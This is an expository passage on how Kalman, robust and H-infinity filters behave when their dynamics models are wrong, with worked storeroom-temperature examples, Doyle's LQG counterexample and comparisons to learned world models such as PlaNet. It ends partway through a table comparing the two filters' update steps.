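# What robust and H-infinity filtering teach about world models whose dynamics are wrong

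## State estimators, world models and wrong models

State estimation combines an imperfect model of how a system moves with noisy or incomplete measurements to work out what the system is doing. A procedure that updates this estimate each time a measurement arrives is called a state estimator, or filter. The best known is the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. It is used to navigate aircraft, ships and spacecraft, and in radar tracking and econometrics. Its guarantees assume that the model is right, and with a wrong model it can settle on an estimate that is far off and attach a small error bar to it. From the late 1960s on, control engineers therefore designed alternatives that give up some accuracy when the model is right to limit the damage when it is wrong.

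A world model is a machine learning model that predicts how an agent's surroundings respond to its actions. A robot, for example, can use one to test actions in simulation before it acts. Like a filter, a world model keeps a running summary of past observations, and its dynamics can be wrong in much the same ways. How much the older work on filters applies to world models depends on how similar the two are.

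### State, measurement and model

*The Kalman Filter* (Matsinos, 2016) introduces its subject with the example of a car with satellite navigation. The car's state is the set of quantities that would be enough to predict its next step, roughly its position and velocity. The measurement is the GPS fix, which is accurate to within a few metres. The model is elementary physics: in one second the car moves by its velocity times one second, adjusted for the driver's use of the accelerator, brakes and steering.

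Neither source is enough alone. The fixes jump from second to second even when the car is parked. The model gives a smooth path, but small errors in velocity add up, and after a few minutes without a fix the predicted position may be on the wrong street. A filter combines the two. It can also estimate quantities that no sensor measures, because the model relates them to measured ones. Matsinos simulated a falling object, gave a filter 1,000 noisy readings of its height and none of its speed, and obtained a usable estimate of the speed as well, though with some systematic deviation.

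A filter's model has a random part too. Process noise represents disturbances to the motion, such as gusts and potholes, and measurement noise represents errors in the sensor. Shlezinger, Revach and colleagues point out in *AI-Aided Kalman Filters* (2024) that, in practice, engineers also use these noise terms to cover the gap between the model and the real system. For example, a constant-velocity model of a car is a crude approximation, so the process noise has to account for every bend in the road.

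### The Kalman filter

The simplest case has a single unknown number x. The model is x(t+1) = f·x(t) + w, with measurements y(t) = h·x(t) + v, where w is process noise with variance q and v is measurement noise with variance r. The filter carries forward the estimate x̂ and the variance P that it computes for the error in x̂ at each step. A raised minus sign marks a value predicted before the new measurement.

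| Step | One number | Several numbers at once |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the state | x̂⁻ = f x̂ | x̂⁻ = F x̂ + B u |
| Predict the error variance | P⁻ = f² P + q | P⁻ = F P Fᵀ + Q |
| Compute the innovation | e = y − h x̂⁻ | e = y − H x̂⁻ |
| Compute the innovation's variance | S = h² P⁻ + r | S = H P⁻ Hᵀ + R |
| Set the gain | K = h P⁻ / S | K = P⁻ Hᵀ S⁻¹ |
| Correct the state | x̂ = x̂⁻ + K e | x̂ = x̂⁻ + K e |
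| Correct the error variance | P = (1 − K h) P⁻ | P = (I − K H) P⁻ |

The top two rows are the predict step and the rest are the update step. In the right-hand column, x̂ is a list of numbers and the capitals are matrices. F moves the state forward by one step; for the car, it adds velocity times elapsed time to position. B u adds the effect of known inputs such as braking. H picks out what the sensor measures, which for a plain GPS fix is position but not velocity. Q and R are the covariances of the two noises, meaning the variances of their components and the correlations between them. I is the identity matrix and ᵀ marks a transpose.

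The innovation e is the difference between the measurement and what the filter predicted it would be. The gain K is the weight the filter gives to the new measurement against its own prediction. Its formula is less arbitrary than it looks. With f = h = 1 and any gain at all, the error variance after the correction is

(1 − K)² P⁻ + K² r.

The left-hand term is the prediction error that remains after the correction, and the right-hand term is the sensor noise that the correction adds. Raising K reduces the first term and increases the second, and their sum is smallest at K = P⁻/(P⁻ + r), which is the Kalman gain. Matsinos derives the matrix version of this sum, known as the Joseph form, and stresses that the shorter formula in the table's last row holds only for the optimal gain. Robust filters deliberately use other gains, so the shorter formula does not hold for them.

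No measurement appears in the rows that compute P⁻, S, K and P, so an engineer can compute the filter's error bars for a whole flight before taking any measurements. *Predictively-Oriented Kalman Filtering* (Shen, Duran-Martin and Oates, 2026) traces this to the assumption that the model is correct, under which the data provide no further information about the size of the errors. When the model is wrong, even a run of enormous innovations has no effect on P. P is therefore best read as a claimed error variance, which may differ from the actual one.

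*Optimization or Architecture* (Greenberg, Yannay and Mannor, 2023) sets out in full the conditions under which the claim is true and the Kalman filter is optimal. F and H must be known and must not depend on the state. Each noise must be independent from one step to the next and always have the same distribution. Q and R must be the true noise covariances, and the starting estimate and its covariance must match the real distribution of starting states. Under these conditions, the Kalman filter has the smallest mean squared error of any estimator that is linear in the measurements, and of any estimator at all if the noise is Gaussian.

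These conditions are easy to violate without noticing. Greenberg and colleagues began with a radar tracking targets that turn and accelerate, where a constant-velocity model is plainly wrong. They then simplified the problem step by step, making the targets fly straight, spreading the flight directions evenly, and giving the radar regular noise that no physical radar has. The conditions still failed, because a Doppler radar measures speed along the line of sight, so H depends on the target's position. That violation alone made the standard recipe, which sets Q and R to the measured noise covariances, the wrong way to tune the filter.

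Most real systems are nonlinear, so engineers use variants of the Kalman filter. The extended Kalman filter, for example, replaces F and H at each step with linear approximations around the current estimate. *Change-Aware Self-Adaptive AI-Aided Kalman Filters With Neural Change Point Detection* (2026) notes that the variants differ in how they propagate means and covariances through the nonlinearity, but that all of them rely on an accurate and complete specification of the dynamics and noise.

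### A running example

One small system is enough to show most of what goes wrong. Suppose that x is the temperature of a closed storeroom, and that the model is

x(t+1) = x(t) + w, y(t) = x(t) + v,

with process noise of variance 0.01 and measurement noise of variance 1. The temperature wanders by about a tenth of a degree between readings, and the thermometer is off by about a whole degree each time. Statisticians know this as the local level model.

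With f = h = 1 and r = 1, the gain is K = P⁻/(P⁻ + 1). The corrected variance is P = (1 − K)P⁻ = P⁻/(P⁻ + 1), which is the same expression, so in this example the claimed error variance always equals the gain. Once the filter has run for a while both numbers stop changing. The predicted variance is then P⁻ = K + q, and putting that into the formula for the gain yields

K² + qK − q = 0, so K = (−q + √(q² + 4q)) / 2.

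*Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (Donker van Heel and Shephard, 2025) gives the same solution. At q = 0.01, the square root is 0.2002 and K is 0.095. The claimed error variance is also 0.095, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.31 degrees, compared with 1 degree for a single reading.

The filter approaches this steady state quickly. If it starts with no information about the temperature, its gain is 1 for the first reading, 0.50 for the second, 0.13 for the tenth and 0.099 for the twentieth. After that, each update moves the estimate by about 0.095 times the innovation. If the prediction is 20.0 and the thermometer reads 21.0, the innovation is 1.0 and the new estimate is 20.095. Donker van Heel and Shephard show that the steady filter is an exponentially weighted average of past readings. Here the weights are 0.095, 0.086, 0.078 and so on, halving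 about every seven steps. Averaging over many readings is the right choice when the temperature barely moves and the thermometer is noisy.

Suppose someone leaves a heater on, so the true temperature rises by 0.1 degrees at every step. The model has no term for a steady rise. Each step is one standard deviation of the process noise, and the average squared step is 0.01, which matches the variance in the model. An engineer who checked only the size of the steps would therefore find nothing wrong. But the model doesn't account for the steps all going in the same direction. Under the model, the temperature would typically move about 1 degree in either direction over 100 steps, while the room actually warms by 10. The estimate lags behind the true temperature, but the claimed variance stays at 0.095.

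### World models

A world model faces a harder version of the car's problem, because it is given neither the physics nor a list of the quantities that make up the state. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced PlaNet, an agent that learned simulated control tasks, such as swinging up a pole on a cart, from small camera images. PlaNet was built around the recurrent state-space model, which *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) still uses as the basis for its robot experiments.

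The model consists of neural networks trained together. An encoder combines each image with what the model has retained from earlier ones to produce a latent state, a learned summary of the observations so far. The model makes all its predictions from this state. The latent dynamics predict the next latent state from the current one and the agent's action. A decoder turns a latent state back into an image, and a reward head predicts the agent's reward in that state.

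The latent state has two components. One, written h, is the memory of a recurrent network:

h(t) = f(h(t−1), s(t−1), a(t−1)),

where a is the action and f is now a neural network. The other, s, is random. A further network takes h(t) and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian from which the model draws s(t). Hafner and colleagues found that they needed both. With only the random component, the model had trouble retaining information over many steps. With only the deterministic one, it could not represent several possible futures, and the planner found its inaccuracies easy to exploit.

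They remark that the whole can be thought of as a non-linear Kalman filter, and its steps correspond to the filter's. After an action, the latent dynamics predict a distribution over the new latent state before the image arrives, which is the predict step. The encoder then uses the image to revise that distribution, which is the update step. Training adjusts both steps together, rewarding latent states from which the decoder can reconstruct the image and penalising the gap between the distributions before and after the image. That gap is loosely analogous to the innovation, but it is measured between two distributions over the latent state instead of in the sensor's units.

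A Kalman filter corrects its estimate using a gain computed from stated noise variances, so an engineer can see why a measurement moved the estimate as far as it did. A recurrent state-space model has no such gain, and how far an image shifts its latent state depends on encoder weights learned from the training data.

The state is learned, too, and its coordinates have no fixed physical meaning. An engineer concerned about wind can design a filter on the assumption that gusts stay below some speed. Seo and Bajcsy explain that such a bound can't be set directly in a latent space, because two nearby latent states may correspond to physically incompatible situations, and a small arbitrary change may produce a state that corresponds to nothing physical. Because the model is also nonlinear, the exact distribution of the latent state is intractable. Training therefore maximises a lower bound on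 the likelihood of the data, and no theorem like the Kalman filter's guarantees that the result is the best estimate available.

The largest difference is how the output is used. A filter's task ends with the estimate, which a controller may then use, whereas PlaNet uses its model to choose actions. Its planner samples many candidate action sequences and runs each through the latent dynamics as a rollout, a sequence of imagined steps in which the model takes its own predictions as input. The planner adds up the predicted rewards, samples new sequences around the best candidates, and repeats. The agent carries out the first action of the resulting plan and replans when the next image arrives. A rollout is like a filter's predict step repeated many times with no update in between, so no measurement corrects an error until the agent has acted. The search also favours actions with high predicted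 rewards, even when those predictions are high only because the model is wrong, a failure known as model exploitation.

The agent's choices also affect its training data, whereas the filter's estimates do not affect the storeroom's temperature. PlaNet starts with a few episodes of random actions and then gathers more by planning with its half-trained model, so the training data come mostly from behaviour the planner already favours.

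### Three ways for a model to be wrong

Misspecification is any mismatch between the model in use and the real system. It helps to sort mismatches by what would have to change to correct the model.

The mildest case is a wrong noise level. Suppose the storeroom thermometer has a noise variance of 4 but the filter assumes 1. The filter then uses a gain of 0.095 when about 0.049 would be best, so its estimate is jumpier than necessary and the variance it computes is too small. PlaNet similarly fixes the noise variance at 1 for every pixel in its decoder and for rewards in its reward head, whatever the true variability. Hafner and colleagues chose these values for convenience, since they turn the likelihood into an ordinary squared error.

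A model can also have the right form and the wrong constants. A car that measures distance by counting wheel turns needs to know the radius of its tyres. If wear has taken 1 per cent off the radius, the car overestimates its distance by ten metres in every kilometre. A robot's world model has the same problem if it is trained on objects of one mass and surface and the robot is then given heavier or more slippery ones. Its networks could describe the new objects well enough with different weights, but the weights it learned describe the old objects.

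Missing structure is worse, because the real system then behaves in ways that no setting of the model's parameters can reproduce. Engineers call such behaviour unmodelled dynamics. In the heater example, no values of q and r turn a directionless random walk into a steady climb. Among world models, the purely deterministic version that Hafner and colleagues tested is a clear example. If the same action in the same situation can lead to two outcomes, a deterministic transition cannot represent both, however long the model is trained.

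The borders between these kinds of error depend on how the model is written. Had the storeroom model included a drift term set to zero, the heater would count as a wrong parameter. With neural networks the distinctions are even less clear. In an example from Seo and Bajcsy, a robot slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, and the result depends on how much oil is on the spatula, which the camera does not show. They observe that a probabilistic world model covers such hidden factors through the spread of its predictions. But the oil, like the heater, is a lasting condition, and a model that draws a fresh random outcome at each step treats it as passing noise unless its memory lets it infer the amount of oil from how the egg has moved so far.

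The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one kind of error can make another worse. Some filters guard against faulty sensors by discounting or rejecting measurements far from the prediction. Shen and colleagues tested several of these on a simulated 60-variable weather-like system whose driving forces switched between two settings during the run. Two of these filters did worse than the ordinary extended Kalman filter. The filters' model of the dynamics was wrong, so they rejected one correct measurement after another and were slower to catch up with the system.

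### From 1960 to the worst-case designs

Kalman published *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems* in 1960. Peter Swerling had described a similar method two years earlier, and Ruslan Stratonovich was working on the nonlinear problem in the Soviet Union at about the same time. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, which hosts a transcription of Kalman's paper, attributes the later research and applications largely to advances in digital computing. His method suited small computers because it updates the last estimate instead of reprocessing the full history. Stanley Schmidt of NASA's Ames Research Center saw that it could be adapted to the nonlinear problem of estimating a spacecraft's path, and the extended version went into the Apollo navigation computer.

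Within the decade, engineers were reporting divergence, an estimation error that keeps growing while the filter runs. Schlee, Standish and Toda published "Divergence in the Kalman filter" in 1967, and Fitzgerald published a paper with almost the same title in 1971. Many practitioners kept the Kalman filter and adjusted its noise levels, either by hand or, as in Raman Mehra's work of the early 1970s, by estimating them from the innovations.

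Others dropped the assumption that disturbances follow a known probability distribution. In separate 1968 papers, Hans Witsenhausen and Fred Schweppe assumed only that disturbances stay within bounds, and computed the set of all states consistent with the measurements. Set-membership estimators are based on this idea. In control theory, John Doyle showed in 1978 that controllers built around a Kalman filter have no guaranteed margin against model errors, and in 1981 George Zames proposed designing feedback systems for the worst disturbance in a class instead of the average one. Krishan Nagpal and Pramod Khargonekar developed the corresponding theory for estimation in 1991. The resulting H-infinity filter bounds the ratio of estimation error energy to disturbance energy, whatever form the disturbance takes.

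## Theory: what a wrong model does to the Kalman filter

For the storeroom with the heater left on, a few lines of algebra give the filter's error exactly. Suppose that the true temperature rises by d at every step and does nothing else, while the filter goes on predicting no change. Let b be the average amount by which the estimate falls short of the truth after a correction. By the next reading the gap has grown to b + d. The correction closes a fraction K of it and leaves (1 − K)(b + d). Once the lag has settled, this must equal b again, so

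b = (1 − K)d / K.

With d = 0.1 and K = 0.095, b is 0.95 degrees, and the estimate trails the room temperature by about nine and a half steps. If the estimate starts out correct, the lag reaches 0.60 degrees after ten steps and 0.90 after thirty.

Thermometer noise adds a random error on top of the bias. Its variance is K/(2 − K) when r = 1, or 0.050. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus this variance, 0.905 + 0.050 = 0.955, which is ten times the 0.095 that the filter reports. A 95 per cent interval based on the reported variance would contain the true temperature only about 6 per cent of the time. If the room temperature also kept its usual random variation, the mean squared error would be 1.00, and the filter's estimate would be only as accurate as the raw thermometer reading.

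The claimed variance stays at 0.095 throughout because its calculation doesn't use the readings. That also makes the problem worse, because a small P keeps the gain small, so the filter is slow to act on readings that contradict it.

### Raising the assumed process noise

The simplest cure is to design the filter as if the temperature wandered more than it does. This is a form of covariance inflation, which means deliberately setting the uncertainty of a filter's model or estimate higher than calculated. A larger assumed q raises the gain, which shortens the lag. The table shows the steady state for four assumed values of q. The true q is 0.01 in the last column, and in the three drift columns the heater's steady rise replaces the random wandering.

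| Assumed q | Gain, and claimed error variance | Bias under drift | Mean squared error under drift | How often a 95% interval holds the truth under drift | Mean squared error when the model is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.95 | 0.955 | 6% | 0.095 |
| 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 80% | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 97% | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 98% | 0.45 |

Tripling q to 0.03 removes about 60 per cent of the error under drift and adds only 16 per cent to the error when the model is right. At q = 0.1, the filter is close to the best that any fixed gain can do against this drift, and its error bars again roughly match its actual errors, but its error when the model is right has risen by three quarters. At q = 1, the bias has almost gone, but the total error is larger than at 0.1 because the filter passes on so much thermometer noise. The H-infinity filter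 also raises the gain in this example, though for a different reason, and has a similar drawback.

Inflation reduces the effects of the model's mistake without correcting it. If the engineer instead added the known rise of 0.1 degrees to the prediction step, the bias would vanish and the original gain of 0.095 would leave a mean squared error of 0.05. The right amount of inflation also depends on the heating that the engineer left out of the model. With a stronger heater that adds 0.5 degrees a step, the setting of 0.1 gives a mean squared error of about 2.0, although the filter computes it as 0.27. The setting of 1, which was too cautious for the weaker heater, gives 0.54.

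Some engineers multiply P by a factor slightly above 1 at each step instead of adding to q. For a single number in steady state, the two methods are equivalent. If q is zero and P is multiplied by α before each reading, the gain settles at 1 − 1/α, so a factor of 1.37 reproduces the gain of 0.27 in the table. Both methods became routine in space navigation and weather forecasting.

### Early analyses and divergence

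Control engineers began to study the gap between the filter's calculated and actual error within a few years of Kalman's paper. Heffes (1966), in *The effect of erroneous models on the Kalman filter response*, considered wrong covariances for the starting state, the process noise and the measurement noise. Price (1968), in *An analysis of the divergence problem in the Kalman filter*, also allowed the dynamics to be wrong. Price derived a recursion for the actual error covariance and linked whether it stays bounded to the stability of the part of the recursion that carries old errors forward.

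Nishimura (1970), in *Modeling Errors in Kalman Filters*, a report from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, brought these analyses together by tracking three covariances at once: the one the filter computes, the one it actually achieves, and the one the best possible filter would achieve. The report contains a guarantee that explains why engineers so often err on the side of too much noise. For the storeroom it takes three lines. Write q′ and r′ for the assumed variances and q and r for the true ones. The same gain K appears in the claimed variance and in the actual one:

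claimed: P_c(new) = (1 − K)²(P_c + q′) + K²r′

actual: P_a(new) = (1 − K)²(P_a + q) + K²r

difference: (1 − K)²(P_c − P_a + q′ − q) + K²(r′ − r)

If the engineer has not understated the starting variance, q or r, every term in the difference is zero or positive at every step, so the claimed variance is an upper bound on the actual one. As the table shows, the claimed variance is never below the error in the last column. But the proof holds only if the dynamics are right. Under drift, the second line gains a bias term that the first line lacks, and at q = 0.03 the actual error of 0.37 is more than twice the claimed variance.

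The error can be large even when it has an upper bound. Nishimura analyzed a spacecraft coasting in a straight line, tracked by noisy range measurements. Setting the initial variance of its speed to either ten times or half the true value caused a marked overshoot in the position error. The filter also performed very badly when the assumed measurement noise was ten times too large.

In all these cases the error settles, but in the divergence that Schlee, Standish and Toda described in 1967 it can keep growing. Suppose the storeroom engineer is sure that the temperature is constant and sets q to zero. The gain then falls as 1/n, where n is the number of readings so far, and the estimate is the plain average of all of them. With the heater on, that average trails the true temperature by d(n − 1)/2, so the error grows with each reading while the claimed standard error shrinks. After 100 readings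 the estimate is 5 degrees too low and the claimed standard error is 0.1 degrees. After 1,000 readings the estimate is 50 degrees too low and the claimed standard error is 0.03 degrees.

Fitzgerald's *Divergence of the Kalman filter* (1971) distinguishes "true" divergence, in which the error grows without limit, from "apparent" divergence, in which it levels off far above the error the filter computes, and demonstrates both with a one-variable system. Fitzgerald also showed that assuming more process noise may or may not cure divergence. It does in the storeroom, because any positive q keeps the gain above zero, so the lag settles. If the heater's output rose by a larger step each time, the lag would grow with the steps, and no fixed q would stop it.

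### What the innovations reveal

P does not depend on the readings, but an engineer can use them to check the filter. Anderson and Moore (1979), in *Optimal Filtering*, list as one advantage of an optimal filter that simple checks during operation can indicate whether it is working correctly. The usual checks use the innovations. When the model is right, the innovations average zero, have the variance S that the filter computes, and are white, meaning that no innovation helps to predict a later one. If one did, the filter would be leaving information unused.

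The chi-squared test checks the size of the innovations. It divides each squared innovation by S, and the result should average 1 for a single sensor, or m for m measurements taken together. Engineers usually take an average well above m as a sign that the filter understates its uncertainty, and an average well below m as a sign that it is too cautious (Or, 2025, *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters*). With the heater on and the lag settled, the average in the storeroom is 1.95. For 50 readings from a correct model, it should lie between about 0.65 and 1.43, so the test would usually detect the heater. A single reading would not reveal it, because the average innovation is 1.05 degrees, exactly one of the filter's own standard deviations.

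A whiteness test looks for correlation over time. Drift shifts all the innovations in the same direction, so the average product of one innovation and the next is about half the average square, whereas a correct model would give zero. But statistical software commonly subtracts the average before it computes correlations. In the storeroom, this removes the heater's entire effect and leaves a correlation of about −0.05, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 50 readings. The engineer therefore has to test the average separately.

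The two tests detect different errors. In the storeroom, the gain depends only on the ratio of q to r, so a filter that sets both four times too high still has the right gain and white innovations. The variance it computes is four times too large, which only the chi-squared test detects. A filter can also pass for some sensors and fail for others. *Extended Kalman Filter-Based State Estimation for a Nine-Compartment Nonlinear Epidemic Model* (2026) reports a filter whose innovations were about the right size for hospital admissions and deaths but too small for vaccinations. The combined statistic was 1.93, below its acceptable range of 2.59 to 3.44, and the innovations were not strictly white, mainly because of the vaccination data.

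Common practice can also distort the test. Tracking systems often discard any measurement whose innovation is too large, which engineers call gating, and compute the statistic from the rest. This lowers the average even when every assumption holds, and Or derives by how much. The formula gives an average of about 0.76 instead of 1 for a perfect one-sensor filter that rejects its most extreme 5 per cent of readings. A procedure that tunes the noise levels until the average returns to 1 will then lower the assumed measurement noise, which tightens the gate and makes the filter discard still more good data.

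Some errors leave no trace in the innovations. If the thermometer always reads 2 degrees high, the estimate settles 2 degrees too high, the predictions agree with the readings, and the innovations are exactly those of a perfect filter. *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) reports an example from a simulated test bed in which a mobile-phone base station tracks a drone by radio reflections. The innovation statistic averaged 0.55 against an expected 3, which would normally suggest that the filter was too cautious. Because the simulation provided the drone's true position, the researchers could also compare the actual error with the covariance the filter reported. The statistic for this comparison averaged 23.29 against an expected 4, so the filter understated its error about sixfold.

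Part of the cause was that the range measurements were about 8 metres too short on average, with a spread of only 2.3 metres. Measurements that agree shrink the claimed error even if they are wrong. The researchers also blamed the constant-velocity model and the fixed altitude that their two-dimensional filter assumed. Changing the assumed measurement noise could not fix this, because raising it enough to make the claimed error match the actual error would push the innovation statistic even further below 3. An engineer who saw only the innovations would have been tempted to lower the assumed noise.

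### Estimating the noise from the data

Innovations can also help correct wrong noise levels. *On the identification of variances and adaptive Kalman filtering* (Mehra, 1970) uses correlations between innovations to test whether a filter is working optimally, then uses the same correlations to estimate Q and R. Differences between successive thermometer readings illustrate the principle. Each difference is one step of process noise plus the new measurement error minus the old one, so its variance is q + 2r. Consecutive differences share one measurement error with opposite signs, so their covariance is −r. An engineer can solve for q and r from the variance and covariance.

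Such a method can correct a wrong noise level, but it also treats every other model error as noise. With the heater on, every difference contains an extra 0.1 degrees. If an engineer assumes the average difference is zero, as the model implies, the estimates are about 0.03 for q and 0.99 for r. The filter is then close to the second row of the table, with an error of about 0.36. If the engineer subtracts the average difference first, the estimate of q is zero. That is correct in a sense, since the temperature no longer moves at random, but a filter with q = 0 and no drift term is the one that diverges. Other estimators would give different numbers, but none can estimate the drift because the model has no drift term.

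The data may not determine the noise covariances even when the form of the model is right. Mehra's technique recovers the process noise covariance Q only if its form is known and it has fewer unknown elements than the number of states times the number of measured variables. For cases with more unknowns, Mehra estimated the best steady-state gain directly. This gives good state estimates, but without Q there is no sound basis for their error bars. *Introduction to the Kalman Filter and Tuning its Statistics* (2015) also notes that the gain can be correct while Q and the measurement noise covariance R are far from their true values.

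Researchers have also disagreed about when the noise covariances can be identified. Alspach (1972), in *Comments on 'On the identification of variances and adaptive Kalman filtering'*, found that Mehra's test for complete identification needed a modification. *On the Identification of Noise Covariances and Adaptive Kalman Filtering*, which returned to the problem about fifty years after Mehra, still described the conditions as disputed and reliable algorithms as scarce, and proposed its own conditions and algorithm. Unmodelled inputs such as the heater add a further difficulty, because autocovariance least squares, a later method in Mehra's line, cannot determine the noise covariances uniquely when a system has unknown inputs (*The Noise Covariances of Linear Gaussian Systems with Unknown Inputs*, 2022).

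A more promising use of the innovations is to extend the model. *An Adaptive Kalman Filter that Learns the Coloring Dynamics* (2026) uses the fact that, if the rest of a linear model is right, the innovations are white exactly when the process noise is. The method adds a small model of the disturbance to the filter's state and adjusts it until the innovations are as nearly white as possible. A constant push is the extreme case of a disturbance correlated over time, so in the storeroom the natural extension would be a second state for the rate of warming. The method works only to the extent that the added structure, which someone still has to choose, can describe the actual disturbance.

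### Doyle's counterexample

So far, a wrong model has made the estimate wrong without affecting the storeroom itself. When a controller acts on the estimate, its actions change the system, and the errors can compound. The standard design of the 1970s was linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, which feeds a Kalman filter's estimate to the controller that would be optimal if the state were known exactly. The combination is optimal if the model is right.

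Engineers also want a stability margin, a measure of how far the real system can depart from the model before the controlled system becomes unstable. In continuous time, an optimal controller with perfect knowledge of the state is guaranteed to keep the system stable as long as the control has at least half its assumed effect. John Doyle showed in 1978 that no margin is guaranteed when a Kalman filter supplies the state.

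*no gain margins lqg* (2017) works through Doyle's example in detail. The system has two states, and its equations in continuous time, with a dot for the rate of change, are

ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w, ẋ₂ = x₂ + m·u + w, y = x₁ + v.

Here u is the control and m is the strength of its effect. The same process noise w pushes both states, and the sensor measures only the first. Without control, the states grow exponentially, so the controller must keep acting. The filter and the controller are both designed for m = 1.

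Solving the two optimisation problems gives one number for each. The filter corrects both state estimates by k times the innovation, where k = 2 + √(4 + σ) and σ is the assumed strength of the process noise. The controller applies u = −g(x̂₁ + x̂₂), where g = 2 + √(4 + ρ) and ρ is the penalty on the states relative to the penalty on control effort. Two true states and two estimates now evolve together, and their joint behaviour depends on a polynomial of degree four. For stability all its coefficients must be positive. The last one is

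1 + (1 − m)kg,

which is positive only if m is less than 1 + 1/(kg). Another coefficient limits how far m can fall below 1.

The product kg explains the fragility. If m is slightly above 1, the control moves the system a little more than the filter predicts. The sensor picks up the difference, the filter multiplies it by k to revise its estimate, and the controller multiplies the revised estimate by g. The resulting action again has slightly more effect than predicted. With k and g both at 10,000, an error of one part in a million in m makes the system unstable. Even with σ and ρ close to zero, where k and g are both 4, their smallest possible values, the system becomes unstable if the control is 6.25 per cent stronger than assumed.

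Covariance inflation can do harm here. Raising σ from near zero to 100, which helped in the storeroom, lifts k from 4 to about 12 and cuts the permitted excess in control strength from 6.25 to about 2 per cent. The effect depends on where the engineer adds the noise. An error in m disturbs only the second state, through the control, whereas Doyle's w disturbs both states equally. If the designer adds a large fictitious noise to the second state alone, the filter allows for the kind of error that actually occurs, and most of the lost margin returns. *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications* (2025) identifies Doyle's counterexample as the origin of a considerable body of 1980s research on restoring the margins. However, a filter designed for fictitious noise is no longer optimal for the real noise.

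Doyle's example uses an unstable system, but he remarked that stable examples are easy to construct, and Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) give one in discrete time in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*. They reduce the sensor noise and the penalty on control effort together and measure how steeply the cost of control rises when a model parameter is wrong. In both the stable example and an unstable one modelled on Doyle's, cutting the two quantities by a factor of 100 eventually makes the cost about 1,000 times as sensitive to the error. In the unstable example, the optimal controller's cost hardly changes, so good nominal performance does not reveal the increased sensitivity. Better sensors make the design more fragile because it then uses the measurements more aggressively.

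Lee and colleagues also consider a model with an error that no fitting can remove. In a variant of the unstable example, the designer fixes one element of the control's effect at slightly the wrong value and estimates another from data. The estimate converges to the true value, but the fixed error remains and adds a cost proportional to its square times the same sensitivity. Depending on the sensor noise and control penalty, that cost can be arbitrarily large, however much data the designer collects.

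They concede that their Doyle-style example is contrived, and engineers have used LQG controllers successfully for decades after checking each design's margins. But the weakness does appear in practical designs. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) compares LQG controllers with a hand-tuned one for the alignment system of the LIGO detectors. Every LQG controller that beat the hand-tuned design on both performance measures had a poor stability margin, and the margins shrank further as the designers put more weight on the distance at which the detector can observe merging neutron stars. The hand-tuned controller met the stability requirements for use in the instrument. The researchers added an H-infinity bound to the LQG design to keep most of the performance gain without losing stability.

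## Theory: the H-infinity filter and its price

The H-infinity bound that the LIGO researchers added to their controller limits how much a system can amplify a disturbance. An H-infinity filter puts the same kind of limit on estimation error. The filter's designer assigns no probabilities to the disturbances and requires only that small ones never cause large errors.

### Estimation as a game

Engineers measure the size of a disturbance by its energy, the sum of its squares over time. The storeroom has three disturbances: the error in the starting estimate x̂₀, the process noise w and the measurement noise v. The filter has to satisfy

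Σ(x − x̂)² < γ² [ (x₀ − x̂₀)²/p₀ + Σw²/q + Σv²/r ]

for every combination of the three. The left side is the energy of the estimation error, and the bracket is the weighted energy of the disturbances. The attenuation level γ bounds the square root of their ratio, so a smaller γ means a more robust filter.

The weights p₀, q and r usually take the values of the Kalman filter's variances, but here they determine how much each error adds to the total energy. With q = 0.01 and r = 1, moving the temperature by 0.1 degrees adds as much energy as a thermometer error of 1 degree. Luo and Hoteit (2011), in *Robust ensemble filtering and its relation to covariance inflation*, call the weights uncertainty weights because the theory attaches no probability distribution to them. Two filters with the same γ but different weights have different guarantees.

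*Game Theory Approach to Discrete Filter Design* (Shen and Deng, 1997) derives the filter from a game between the designer and an opponent called nature. Nature chooses the disturbances to maximize the error energy minus γ² times the disturbance energy, and the designer chooses the estimates to minimize the same quantity. If the designer can keep it at or below zero, the guarantee holds. Shen and Deng show that the game has a saddle point, where neither player gains by changing strategy alone. At that point every measurement equals the filter's prediction, so the innovations are zero and do not reveal nature's disturbances.

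For a filter in steady state, the guarantee can also be stated in terms of frequency. de Souza explains in *H∞ and Robust Estimation* that the H-infinity norm of a system is its largest amplification at any frequency. (The H stands for Hardy space, a class of functions, and the infinity sign for taking a maximum.) A Kalman filter instead minimises the average over all frequencies, which can leave a high peak. In the storeroom, its error energy is up to 1.90 times the disturbance energy when the disturbances are constant, but only about 0.005 times when they change sign at every step. The heater is a constant disturbance, which is the kind the Kalman filter handles worst.

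Around 1990 Michael Grimble, Uri Shaked and others applied Zames's worst-case criterion to filtering, at first mainly with polynomial and frequency-domain methods that gave no simple recursion. In *Filtering and smoothing in an H∞ setting*, Nagpal and Khargonekar (1991) allowed any noise with bounded energy and treated both known and unknown starting states. They linked the existence of a filter to a Riccati equation, the type of equation that a Kalman filter uses to update P.

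### One changed term

The resulting filter looks almost the same as Kalman's. The table gives the filtered, or a posteriori, version, which includes the current measurement in its estimate.

| Step | Kalman filter | H-infinity filter |
|---|---|---|
| Set the gain | K = P⁻Hᵀ(HP⁻Hᵀ + R)⁻¹ | the same |
| Correct the state | x̂ = x̂⁻ + K e | the same |
| Update P | P⁻¹ = (P⁻)⁻¹ + HᵀR⁻¹H | P⁻¹ = (P⁻)⁻¹ + HᵀR⁻¹H − γ⁻²LᵀL |
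| Predict the next P | P⁻ = FPFᵀ + Q | the same |

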